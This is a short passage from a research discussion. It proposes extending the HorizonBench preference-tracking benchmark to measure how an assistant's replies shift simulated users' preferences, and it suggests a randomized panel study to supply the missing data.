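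A model that tracks changes in what people want might be able to replace the protocol's surveys by inferring people's current wants from their conversations. The scores so far suggest that current models would miss many changes, although Li and colleagues chose their questions to be hard.

HorizonBench could test influence if its program let the assistant's replies affect the user's next preferences. An experimenter could then run the same invented user through the same life events twice, once with the assistant being tested and once with one that gives neutral replies, and compare the two users at the end. The program stores every preference at every step, so it could fill in the whole table, but somebody would have to write the rule for how replies change people. Li and colleagues' panel can't supply that rule, because it recorded how preferences moved around events in people's lives and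 didn't vary their use of an assistant. Running the panel again, with half of the participants randomly assigned to use an assistant for the thirteen weeks, would begin to provide the data.
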